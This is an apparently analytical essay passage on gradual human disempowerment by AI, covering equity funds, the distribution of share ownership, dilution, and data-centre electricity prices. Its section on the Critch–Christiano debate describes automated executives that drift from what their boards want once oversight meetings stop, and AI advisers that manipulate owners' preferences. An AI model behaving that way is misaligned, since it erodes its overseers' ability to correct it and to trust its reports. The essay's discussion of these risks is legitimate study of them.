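Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would go much further, making certain AI companies transfer half their equity to a public fund under a seven-member commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*. The fund would pay the public directly as it grew, and the government would get votes and board seats. About seven in ten Americans supported such a transfer in a June survey cited by Schena (2026) in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*.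 But the bill was still a proposal at the end of August, and the companies or their shareholders might challenge it in court if it passed.

President Trump raised the idea of a national wealth fund in February 2025. Schena, who studies such funds, sees little progress since then. The administration has instead bought stakes in individual companies, in 30 deals worth $27 billion. Any income from these stakes goes to the government and isn't earmarked for a particular purpose. Schena knows of no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people who had lost work.

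Public stakes in AI companies could also create a small version of the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that the stakes would give the government a financial reason to help the companies grow. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may be looking for insurance against regulation. If citizens' payments rose with AI profits, voters might also become reluctant to support strict rules. The votes and board seats in Sanders's bill are meant to provide some control along with the money, though seven commissioners would exercise most of it on the public's behalf.

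### Whether anyone could introduce such payments quietly

Defenders of the visibility argument can reasonably reply that a government can't start sending money to most of the population without saying why. It needs a law, a budget and a tax that somebody will resist, and opponents will ask where the wages went. Switzerland had a national debate about basic income long before any such crisis, and about 77% of voters rejected the proposal in a 2016 referendum. Even a settlement that AI companies designed would provoke an argument, and Andy Hall expects such settlements to fail.

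The reply is convincing for a payment of 10% of output. It is weaker for a payment of 0.5%, which isn't much more than the share of American output already spent on food assistance. A government could also reach a large total gradually, by lowering the pension age one year and relaxing the rules on disability benefits the next. Each step would make the news, but people might never debate the total.

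An event that everyone notices doesn't always lead to a fight, either. In March 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a package that included payments of up to $1,200 per adult. Everyone knew about the money and why it was coming. The emergency made people less inclined to argue, and the debates that followed were mostly about how much to pay and who should qualify. A debate about AI payments could go the same way, with people arguing for months about whether $800 or $1,200 a month was fair, and hardly at all about who ran the companies that paid for it.

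Alaska has had such arguments the longest. The state invests part of its oil revenue in the Permanent Fund, now worth $91 billion, and since 1982 it has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend. According to Schena, the dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 for 2026. In 1999, politicians asked Alaskans whether the state could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and about 83% voted no.

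Even so, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, after oil prices fell. A state senator sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend had to go through the ordinary yearly budget, where legislators could reduce it and the governor could veto it. Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising to restore full payments. Since then, the dividend has risen and fallen with oil prices and with how much legislators were willing to approve. Consistent with the visibility argument, Alaskans noticed the cut immediately and knew whom to blame, but electing Dunleavy has not restored a reliable payment.

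People without elections have fewer ways to resist cuts, though they aren't always powerless. Saudi Arabia cut its state employees' allowances in September 2016 and restored them seven months later, amid public discontent. In 2020, after another fall in oil prices, it cancelled a cost-of-living allowance and tripled its sales tax to 15%, which remained.

### A payment or a possession

Legally, Social Security resembles Alaska's dividend more than a purchased pension, although American pensioners often think they have bought theirs with their contributions. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, paid into the system for 19 years and began to draw a pension in 1955. The government deported him the next year because he had once belonged to the Communist Party, and it stopped his payments. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against him, holding that his contributions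 had not given him a property right to the pension and that Congress had kept the power to change the scheme.

Ten years later, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court held that officials must give people a hearing before stopping certain welfare payments. This protects an individual from an arbitrary official, but it doesn't stop a legislature from abolishing the programme for everyone.

Property has stronger protection, because the American constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation if it takes a person's house or shares for public use. The form in which people receive their part of the gains from AI therefore matters. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes how Trump administration officials reportedly discussed putting AI shares into either "Trump Accounts" (personal investment accounts for children) or a state fund. Each new legislature can change what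 people receive from a state fund, but it would have to take people's property to empty their own accounts.

Anthropic's proposed investment accounts are also personal. It wants governments to start them before any disruption is visible, because investments need years to grow, but it admits that they would do little for anyone who lost a job soon. The same constitutional protection makes such accounts harder to fund, since AI companies could invoke it against a law that took half their shares.

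A legal claim also needs a court that will enforce it and a government that will obey the court. In the example with the 10% payment, suppose the state wanted to keep the money for itself. It could end a yearly payment by changing the budget, but if households held shares, it would have to defy its own judges or rewrite the constitution, which would take longer and attract far more attention. The delay would give people time to respond, provided they still had some way to make the government back down.

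## Ownership: if people hold the shares

Shareholders receive income without a legislature having to approve it each year, and many people already own shares. Davidson relies on this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* when he argues that humans would keep their economic power after they stopped earning wages.

If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to the humans who own it. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to what a system needs to keep running, because companies can quickly build more computers whenever AI labour is worth more than it costs. If the wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

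Suppose the economy produces 1,000 a year. In the first case, human owners receive all of it. In the second, AI systems might receive 100 for electricity and chips, which leaves 900 for the owners. In the third, AI systems earn 600 and pay half in tax, so people receive 400 from their assets and 300 from the government. This last arrangement is less secure because people would depend on the government for more than 40% of their income, and AI systems would have 300 a year to save and invest.

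Davidson also doubts that AI systems would come to own much. Competition gives business owners good reason to let AI run their businesses unsupervised, but no obvious reason to let it keep the profits. He therefore expects wealth to become extremely concentrated among humans, with a few people still in charge.

### Which humans own the shares

Gallup found in April 2026 that 58% of American adults own stock, directly or through a fund or retirement account, according to an article on the site of the radio station KBEW 98 Country. The other 42% own none, and many owners have little. In 2025, only 19.0% of families held shares in individual companies, and their typical holding was worth $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*). At a return of 5%, that holding earns $1,500 a year.

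The US Federal Reserve estimates what households at each level of wealth own. The table scales its figures for the third quarter of 2025 down to 1,000 households that own 1,000 shares between them. It combines percentages from *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) with dollar totals from series such as *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026) and *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026).

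| Households, ranked by wealth | Shares the group owns | Shares per household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 | 236 | 236 |
| Next 9 | 266 | 30 |
| Next 90 | 371 | 4 |
| Next 400 | 116 | 0.3 |
| Poorest 500 | 11 | 0.02 |

The richest ten households own just over half of the shares. The figures leave out workplace retirement plans such as 401(k)s, which the Federal Reserve counts as pensions, so they understate what middle-class families own. Even so, the 400 middle-class households in the fourth row owned only 110 of the 1,000 shares in 2019, down from 212 in 2002, and they have recovered very little since.

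Suppose machines do all the work, output rises tenfold, and households receive all of it in proportion to these shares. Each household in the fourth group would get nearly three times today's average household income, while each of the poorest 500 households would get about 22% of that average. The economy would have to grow about 45-fold for the poorest households' dividends to match today's average household income. Houses and pensions would make up some of the shortfall, but not for people who have neither.

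If people had to live on the assets they own today, half of American households could face absolute disempowerment during an economic boom. That would be obvious, which supports the visibility argument. For the decline to stay comfortable for most people, someone would first have to spread share ownership more widely, perhaps through a public wealth fund.

Wealth from shares also varies with age. Families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest in America, thanks to rising share prices, while the youngest families have become poorer over the past three years, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). A graduate who can't find a first job has no wages to buy shares with, and if she inherits some at sixty, she will have spent most of her life without them.

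She might also lose her chance of catching up. The blog No Set Gauge argues that once AI does all work, including starting companies, nobody will be able to get rich by founding one, and that everyone will earn the same return on investments because their AI advisers will be roughly equally good. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises the likely result as permanent, stagnant inequality. A family with a thousandth of its neighbour's wealth would still have a thousandth of it centuries later, even if both had become extremely rich.

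### Would people notice the concentration?

Journalists do notice the concentration of wealth. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that the richest 1% of American households hold 32.5% of household wealth, the most since records began in 1989, while the bottom half holds 2.3%. CBS News had covered an earlier record of 31.7%, set in the third quarter of 2025. A gap is also opening within the top 1%. According to *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown 68%.

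But anyone who wants to deny that inequality is getting worse can quote an official figure. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that median family income rose 7% after inflation between the two surveys, while mean income fell 6%. Income inequality narrowed slightly because incomes grew modestly at the bottom and declined at the top. Income can become more equal while wealth becomes less equal, which makes inequality a confusing warning sign.

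People who own a few shares may not feel alarmed. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom, and attributes the rally to AI. A retired teacher whose savings have grown by a third can see from her statement that she had a good year, but not that somebody else's savings doubled.

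These figures have a more basic problem as a warning about AI. They compare households only with one another, so the groups' shares always add up to 100%. If AI-run companies came to own themselves and grew to be worth a hundred times everything households owned, the top 1% could still hold 32.5% of household wealth. To detect this shift, statisticians would have to measure how much of the economy households own in total.

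### Christiano's question about the shareholders

In Critch's production web, companies end up serving neither their shareholders nor anyone else. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano challenged this in a 2021 exchange with Critch in the comments under the story. He asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could vanish from the whole network if each company's AI tries to benefit its own. A company with loyal AI would also automate everything, trade with the other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains why it would invest heavily, but not why the eventual proceeds would go to anything other than what the shareholders want.

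Christiano also asked why a loyal automated chief executive wouldn't simply explain to the board where things were heading. Critch answered that by then the board would have told it not to. At first the two would meet regularly so that the board could correct the system's course. The meetings would slow the company down, rivals that skipped them would pull ahead, and the board would tell the system to carry on without the meetings. The system might warn that its decisions would drift away from what the board wanted, and the board would reply that "done is better than perfect". Every board would wish the others would stop, but they wouldn't agree to do so, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle.

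Christiano thought such a system was plainly misaligned. To him, an assistant that keeps its employer happy day to day while moving further from what the employer really wants is a standard example of the failure alignment research exists to prevent. He said the same of a system that takes someone's property and won't return it on request.

Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that if you multiply a number by itself a million times, one is still one, but 0.9999 becomes practically zero. He fears that many small departures from what people want, each of which a board accepts, could add up to a disaster that no board would have accepted. The arithmetic fits if the errors accumulate, but not if people correct them along the way, as a driver makes small corrections to stay in her lane.

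A third commenter suggested that the two were really disagreeing about how hard the check-ins would be. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, a system that needed them would be only slightly misaligned, and boards would be dropping a safeguard that took little effort. If each took a large fraction of the effort of training the system, Christiano's description would fit better. Carl Shulman, another participant, expected governments to step in before things went that far.

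Christiano's question exposes a gap in the story, and Critch's answer fills only part of it. A board that has stopped supervising decisions can still see whether dividends arrive. If profits stopped reaching shareholders, the first people to lose would be rich, well advised and used to suing companies, so the warning would come early and reach people with influence. Critch's mechanism is more worrying if the dividends keep coming, because the owners then have no financial reason to restore supervision, and whatever the companies are doing wrong has to show up somewhere other than the dividends. Another commenter noted that companies pursue a high share price, which isn't the same as the good of their shareholders. For example, a company can raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe.

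### What agents keep for themselves

Economists have studied for decades how owners lose out to the people who run things for them. Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, applied this work to Christiano's earlier scenario, in which AI systems get very good at pursuing easily measured goals such as profit. Investors in that scenario are manipulated by their advisers into thinking they are making a difference, and people gradually lose influence over society's direction.

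In this literature, an agent is someone a person pays to act for them. An agent who knows things the employer can't see can earn "agency rents", or gains beyond the ordinary price of the work. A builder earns a rent by telling a customer who doesn't know better that a job needs three weeks, charging for three, and finishing in two. Hanson expects rents to grow roughly in proportion to the work agents do, so if they do twice as much for us, they take about twice as much in rents and we still gain overall. He saw nothing in the research to suggest that rents would grow so large that people would be worse off than if they had never hired the agent.

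The research also does not show that smarter agents are worse, all else equal. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses they predict are modest. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects that the child would do better with more capable managers.

Edward V of England is an awkward case for him. In 1483 the twelve-year-old king had a very capable protector in his uncle Richard, who took the throne for himself within three months. But that wasn't really an agency rent, because Richard used his position to take the kingdom rather than to overcharge for running it.

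Alexis Carlier and Davidson made much the same distinction when they reviewed the literature the following year. They observed that if an agent spends her earnings on a gun and later shoots her employer, the loss falls outside any model of agency rents. When they asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents, he said ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems rich as a group. He thought people would also be richer in absolute terms, much as Americans gain from a richer China, unless they came into conflict with the AI systems, but that they would lose their share of influence over the future.

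Ordinary rents can add up the way fees do in an investment fund. Suppose a fund earns 5% a year and the manager keeps one percentage point. After forty years an investor has nearly five times her original money, but about a third less than she would have had without the fee. The manager has become wealthy, and the investor is still happy with her return. Fund fees are listed in a brochure, but rents come from what the employer can't observe, so owners would have trouble noticing them even if they looked.

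Carlier and Davidson found reasons to expect both larger and smaller rents from AI. Rents tend to rise when a task is complex and hard to monitor, but companies can copy an AI system cheaply, so an owner could choose among many competing agents and pick the one that accepts the smallest rent. They also warn against relying on the literature either way, because researchers almost always assume that courts enforce contracts, and small changes in the assumptions greatly alter the results. After an extensive search that included asking specialists, they found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent. Hanson's claim that the research shows no special danger from clever agents is therefore weaker than it sounds, since researchers have rarely modelled an agent cleverer than its employer.

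Owners could also lose out if AI shapes what they want. Kulveit, in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), compares people living with much more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents. Parents can usually change what the child wants, sometimes by manipulation but often by explaining consequences or introducing her to something new. An owner in that position might give all the orders and receive all the profits, even though her AI advisers had shaped what she wanted. Economists usually take preferences as given, so their measures would still show her getting what she wants.

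### How fast a share shrinks

Even if owners collect every dividend, their share of the economy can shrink because they spend some of the money. Critch suspected that businesses that pursue only growth would overtake everyone else. Christiano replied with an example in which the average owner saves 99% of their income and you save 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, your share of it has fallen by about half.

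Under the simplest assumptions the fall is smaller. Suppose everyone lives on investments that earn the same return and grow continuously. Your wealth then grows at 95/99 of the economy's rate, so when the economy has grown by a factor of 10,000, your wealth has grown by

10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900

and 6,900 is 69% of 10,000. Your share has fallen by about 31%. Christiano doesn't give his working, so he may have had a different model in mind or simply been estimating. For your share to halve under the simple assumptions, the economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold.

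Either figure supports his point that an owner who spends a small amount loses very little influence. The time this loss takes depends on the economy's growth rate. At 3% a year, an economy needs about 310 years to grow 10,000-fold, and at 30% a year it needs about 35. Christiano adds that taxes already move far more money from high savers to low savers than this gap would.

But a 95% savings rate, though easy for a billionaire, is impossible for a family living on a modest portfolio. The same formula gives much worse results for people who spend more.

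| You save (others save 99%) | Your wealth multiplies by | Your share, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900 | 69% |
| 80% | 1,700 | 17% |
| 50% | 105 | 1% |
| 0% | 1 | 0.01% |

Someone who saves half of her investment income becomes 105 times richer but loses 99% of her share of total wealth. She is unlikely to feel disempowered, because the loss would be visible only in national statistics. The family in the last row, which spends every dividend, keeps its original wealth but doesn't share in the growth. So the people with the fewest shares would be diluted fastest, and the owners who kept their influence would mostly be those who already had a lot of it.

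Critch raised a different objection, that the easiest way for a careful owner to keep up would often be to invest in or copy the businesses that care only about growth, which would help those businesses take over. Christiano asked why they would be better at growing, since an owner who values human welfare can invest just as shrewdly as one who doesn't and spend the proceeds later. He also asked for a concrete example of how production-minded companies in the United States and China would cooperate better than the two countries could. A company that gave its best techniques to foreign rivals, he argued, would lose money. Critch didn't supply an example that settled the question.

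Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects dilution to come from newcomers instead. He draws a comparison with the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which held most of the capital and controlled the political system. Because railways and factories needed enormous investment, the aristocracy looked ideally placed to benefit. Within one or two centuries it had become a minor force, in many countries without violence.

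Part of his explanation is that the valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and much of the growth went to new firms. An aristocrat could in principle have bought a slice of everything, as people now do with index funds, though even those don't hold most start-ups. A business in a fast-growing field may need so little outside money that its founders keep most of the shares. Landlords also couldn't charge industrialists the full value of a site, because they understood farming and not manufacturing. Human investors would face a similar problem with AI-run businesses they didn't understand, and those businesses could keep the returns that the investors didn't know to ask for.

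Millidge says that even a 1% leak to newcomers in each round of growth would eventually dilute the original owners away. That is true, but it could take a very long time. Suppose newcomers take 1% of new wealth and existing owners divide the rest in proportion to what they hold. After 10,000-fold growth, the original owners still have about 91% of their former share. If newcomers take half, the original owners keep only 1% of their former share. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today, and if he's right, dilution could be rapid.

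However, the newcomers who displaced the aristocracy were people. Humans as a whole could lose their share this way only if AI systems owned property, and Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build AI that acts independently for its own ends. He thinks such AI would more likely come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy. On this point he is closer to Davidson than his title suggests. He also expects people's living standards to rise throughout, so wages and consumption would not reveal the change. He suspects that people could lose control long before they lose ownership, because shareholders already struggle to direct managers who know the business better and care about it more.

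### Capital that no person directs

Kulveit thinks arguments like Davidson's infer human influence too quickly from human ownership. In a discussion under his 2026 essay, he imagined a wealthy philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science. AI systems govern it, because the philanthropist considers humans less reliable guardians. The foundation keeps the patents on its discoveries and reinvests the income. The philanthropist may later change his mind, but by then he no longer controls the foundation.

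A human provided the money, and the AI systems do what he asked, so this isn't misaligned AI in the usual sense. An economist might well count the foundation's assets as capital income belonging to humans, and Kulveit says Philip Trammell's accounting in another essay would do so. But no person receives the income or has any say in how the foundation uses it. Kulveit concludes that humans could end up owning almost nothing without any AI system disobeying its instructions.

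The example is more troubling once saving is taken into account. A foundation like this has no family to support, so it can reinvest all its income. Suppose it starts with a thousandth of all wealth, while households own the rest and save half of their investment income. If both earn the same return, the foundation will own as much as all the households combined by the time they are about 1,000 times richer, and its share will keep growing after that. No one will have taken anything from the households, and few of them would be likely to complain.

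Official statistics might even hide it, because the Federal Reserve's main national balance sheet puts households and nonprofit organisations in one sector. A reader who checked whether "households" still owned most of the country's wealth could be counting the foundation's assets too.

Governments have dealt with owners that never die before. In 1279 Edward I of England restricted gifts of land to the Church because he and other lords were losing the payments they collected when a landholder died. American law now makes most private foundations pay out about 5% of their investments each year, though a foundation that earned 30% would still grow quickly. Kulveit's foundation might not cost anyone money for a long time, so governments might not have Edward's reason to restrict it.

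Davidson's argument also depends on a state that keeps enforcing people's claims to their shares. As Kulveit points out, a property right is often just a row in a database that a state or company runs.

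## Rising consumption and the prices of scarce things

If AI-run industry makes nearly everything cheaper, a family may not mind that its share of the economy is shrinking. But this applies only to things that industry can make more of. A family has to compete with everyone else who wants land, or who wants electricity while there are too few power stations.

### How a price index can stay flat

Statisticians measure the cost of living with a consumer price index. They list what households buy, weight each item by its share of spending, and track what the same purchases cost over time. If households spend 30% of their money on housing and rents rise by 50%, housing adds 15 percentage points to the index.

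In a hypothetical country of ten households, eight spend $30,000 a year each and two spend $180,000 each. AI halves the price of manufactured goods and digital services. Meanwhile, data centres and automated factories compete with people for land and power, so housing, food and energy become more expensive.

| | Price change | Share of all spending | Share for each of the eight | Share for each of the two |
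|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | −50% | 30% | 15% | 40% |
| Digital services | −50% | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| Housing | +50% | 30% | 45% | 20% |
| Food | +40% | 10% | 16% | 6% |
| Energy | +60% | 10% | 16% | 6% |
| Cost of the same purchases | | no change | +27% | −18% |

The items that got cheaper take 25 points off the index and the items that got more expensive add 25, so official inflation is zero. But each of the eight poorer households now needs $38,100 to buy what $30,000 used to buy. This doesn't show up in the index because households are weighted by how much they spend, and the two rich households do 60% of the spending.

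A flat index would also distort the wage figures, because economists use it to calculate real wages. If a worker in one of the eight households earned the same pay as before, her official real wage would be unchanged, although her pay would buy 21% less of what she needs. If her mother's pension were tied to the index, as American Social Security is, it wouldn't rise.

The eight households would know about their own rent. They could make up some of the loss by buying more of whatever had become cheap, but an extra television would do little to compensate for less heating. A flat index might still mislead officials and better-off voters, who would have to decide whether the complaints were justified. Homeowners might not join in the complaints, since higher land prices make their houses more valuable.

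### What competition law would catch

In Critch's production web story, cheap goods also protect the companies in court because of the consumer welfare standard. The standard took hold in American antitrust law in the late 1970s, after the legal scholar Robert Bork argued that courts had been protecting inefficient firms from competition at consumers' expense.

Antitrust law would cover some kinds of misconduct. A court could act if the web's construction companies agreed to fix the price of houses, or if two of them merged and could then charge more or build worse houses. Courts sometimes also consider harm to suppliers. In 2022 a federal judge blocked a merger between two large publishers because it would probably have reduced what they paid authors for expected bestsellers.

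However, a company that sells at low prices generally breaks the law only if it charges less than its own costs and can expect to recover the loss by raising prices later. An automated company with tiny costs wouldn't need to do either. The standard also does little about a company with too much political influence, or one whose board no longer understands it. Lina Khan, who later led the Federal Trade Commission, argued in a 2017 article about Amazon that a focus on short-term prices misses the power a company gains when its rivals come to depend on it.

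The standard also would not stop a bidding war. An automated company that pays more for a field than a farmer can afford is competing, and antitrust law exists to encourage competition. Food might become more expensive without anyone breaking the law. The standard is therefore weak both when goods are cheap and when necessities are expensive because they are scarce.

Critch's story probably relies on it too heavily, though. Governments also set electricity rates, decide what people can build on a piece of land, and approve connections to the grid. They can refuse a permit without proving that a company has overcharged anyone.

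### Competition for land and energy

Kulveit and colleagues describe how some goods could be cheap while necessities are expensive. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, especially if they could use them more efficiently. As people's share of spending shrank, firms might also stop making resource-intensive goods for them. Entertainment would still be abundant because cognitive work would be cheap, so people might have endless virtual worlds to explore but struggle to pay for basic needs.

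The prices of scarce things would make people's smaller share of the economy obvious, though it is otherwise hard to notice. Suppose people's consumption doubles from 60 to 120 while output grows from 100 to 1,000. The amount of land is fixed, and every buyer, whether a family or an AI-run company, spends a tenth of its money on it. Total spending on land rises from 10 to 100, so land costs ten times as much. People's own spending on land rises only from 6 to 12, so their share of the land falls from 60% to 12% even though their income has doubled.

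That would be hard to hide, but it happens only if AI industry competes with people for the same things. A data centre in a desert with its own solar panels uses very little that households need. Where the two do compete, people might face both higher prices and lower wages, since scarce land also pushes wages down in Barnett's argument.

The timing is less clear. Kulveit and colleagues make it part of absolute disempowerment, their more extreme scenario, but suggest that costs might rise before any necessity becomes unavailable. In Critch's story, farmland and water run short only after people have lost the power to stop the companies.

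But companies under human control can also outbid households when they want more of something than suppliers can quickly provide. Ordinary technology companies have already done so in parts of the United States.

### The effect on electricity bills

From 2019 to 2024, American household electricity prices rose roughly in line with inflation. In 2025 they rose more than twice as fast, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026), a review supported by Google's charitable arm. The review attributes the increases to causes that vary by region, including extreme weather, gas prices and grid repairs as well as growing demand. In Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada, inflation-adjusted prices fell between 2019 and 2025.

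The strongest evidence that data centres raise electricity costs comes from the area served by PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for about 66 million people in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to promise to be available in a future year. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates what each auction would have cost without data centres. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions to data centres.

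The effect on total bills is much smaller, because these auctions are only one part of the cost of power. PJM's wholesale cost rose by half, from $76 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 to $114.50 in the first half of 2026. The monitor attributes $11.11 of the later figure to data centres. That would add about $10 to the monthly bill of a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, if the supplier passed on the full amount. The monitor's estimates leave out any effect data centres had on the price of energy itself or on transmission (Utility Dive, 2026), so the true figure may be higher.

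In one auction, Utility Dive reports, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that data centres added came from ones that companies had not yet built. Employment figures describe what has already happened, but an auction for future supply charges people for what planners expect. Its prices could therefore give an unusually early warning, though people could also end up paying for a bad forecast. In November, state consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from its forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026).

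### The dispute over the cause

Nationally, however, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that the growth of data centres between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's electricity rate by about 6%. Two of the three work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies largely fund.

Comparing states directly could mislead, because companies may put data centres where they expect power to stay cheap. The three economists therefore used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 plan gave each state. This length helps predict where companies later put data centres, but the planners didn't have electricity prices in mind. However, highways also attract warehouses and factories, which may separately affect power prices. The link between highways and data centres is also fairly weak, though a test that allows for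 this still ruled out a price increase.

More demand can lower the price of electricity by spreading a utility's fixed costs over more sales. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, each of which costs 5 cents to generate. It has to charge 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 500 million. The utility runs its less efficient plants more often, so generation now costs 6 cents, but it can charge everyone 12.7 cents. If it also has to build new plants and lines that cost another $100 million a year, it must charge 19.3 cents.

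Data centres can therefore lower bills while the grid has spare capacity and raise them once it doesn't. This would explain most of the disagreement, since the 6% estimate stops in 2024 and the high prices from PJM's auctions apply from 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that limits on supply could reverse their result. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) similarly finds that growing demand has usually coincided with lower prices nationally, but that planned data centres have already raised prices in PJM.

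Others blame PJM itself. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rebuilds the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimates that errors in PJM's version cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. That could be right and data centres could still be partly to blame, because they are a large part of why PJM is short of capacity, and a badly designed auction makes any shortage more expensive.

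The next few years look worse for households. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen in Texas if companies built all 371 data centres they have announced there. Household power would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the summer season, or about $15 more a month for the same home. Charges for new transmission lines would account for 32% of the increase, and the other 68% would come from the wholesale market, where higher demand raises the price of everyone's electricity. A rule that made data centres pay for their own lines would therefore leave most of the increase in place.

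### What voters and governments did

Ten or fifteen dollars a month is small compared with the wage losses in most accounts of automation, but the political reaction was large. USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026) found that Google searches for "electricity prices" reached a record in March 2026, about eight times their historical average. In a Gallup poll that month, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant.

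In the November midterm elections, ten states had a total of 41 local measures about data centres on the ballot. Voters went against the industry in 40 of them, according to Gioino's *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who had promised to be tough on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

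In May, in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Andy Hall noted that at most 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important issue. He predicted that a real backlash, with concrete demands for punitive policies, would start only if unemployment rose by at least two percentage points and people blamed AI. Six months later, voters were demanding limits on data centres even though unemployment was about 4%.

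Hall's answer, which he credits to the writer Matthew Yglesias, is that opposition to data centres may have less to do with AI than with people not wanting a large building near their homes. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) partly supports this, listing land use and local control among voters' concerns, along with energy bills. But Hall's answer doesn't easily explain why people would rather live near a nuclear plant than a data centre, or why the issue helped decide statewide elections.

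So rising prices can provoke a political response before falling wages do. The labour share was at a record low in the same year, but there was no local vote on it. This is partly because a data centre has an address, an owner and a planning application that angry residents can oppose at a hearing, whereas there is no hearing when an employer quietly stops hiring graduates.

The signal was loud but not necessarily accurate. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans expected a local data centre to raise electricity prices, although data centres had probably been lowering them in much of the country. People who suspect AI of harming them before it does may respond sooner once it does, which supports the visibility argument. But they may lose interest if their bills fall.

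Governments acted, in some cases before the election. In March the White House issued a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", which seven large technology companies signed. New York stopped issuing permits for the largest new data centres for up to a year, and the industry feared other states would do the same, according to Long and Webb (2026) in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*. Greg Abbott, then the Republican governor of Texas, halted new grid connections until the state completed an audit. PJM asked the federal regulator to approve an emergency auction for more power. PJM's monitor wants data centres to buy their capacity separately so that other customers don't pay for it.

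*Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) cites an energy analytics firm's estimate that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity are at risk after the midterms, almost five times what Zhou and colleagues modelled for Texas. A lasting slowdown on that scale would seriously constrain the industry. But Gioino notes that companies can move blocked projects to places that welcome them, and building unions want the jobs.

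Most of the other measures would reduce how much data centres raise household electricity bills without making the data centres smaller. In the Texas model, letting companies build gas plants beside their data centres cuts the increase in household rates from 1.64 cents to 0.92. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) finds a lag in grid construction three years after an area's first data centre, which suggests that some shortages are temporary.

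Unlike electricity, the supply of land can't grow much, so its price would keep rising if demand from AI industry kept growing. But that pressure could take decades to reach most households. Rising electricity bills were an early warning because the industry grew faster than utilities could build. If it had grown more slowly, or supplied its own power from the start, bills might have stayed flat and voters would have had much less to object to, even if the same machines had ended up doing the same work.

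## When economic loss becomes political protest

American voters fought data centres over ten or fifteen dollars a month. Losing a job costs a household far more, so job losses ought to provoke much stronger opposition. That depends on people connecting their losses to AI and demanding a remedy, which are the third and fourth premises of the visibility argument.

### When anxiety becomes a backlash

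In May 2026, Andy Hall argued in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that Americans were anxious about AI but not yet demanding the punitive policies that would amount to a backlash. He estimated that at most 1% of voters named AI as the most important issue, based on an April Fox News poll that asked them to answer in their own words. Answers that fit none of the pollsters' categories totaled 1%, so no more than that could have named AI.

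Hall also used coding agents to collect the AI bills that state legislators had proposed or passed over three years. Most dealt with immediate problems, especially child safety and schools. The bills about work mainly limited how employers could use AI to monitor staff or to decide whom to hire and fire. Republican bills tended to focus on collecting data and planning for workforce changes. He found no state or federal bill that proposed populist measures in response to the prospect of mass unemployment.

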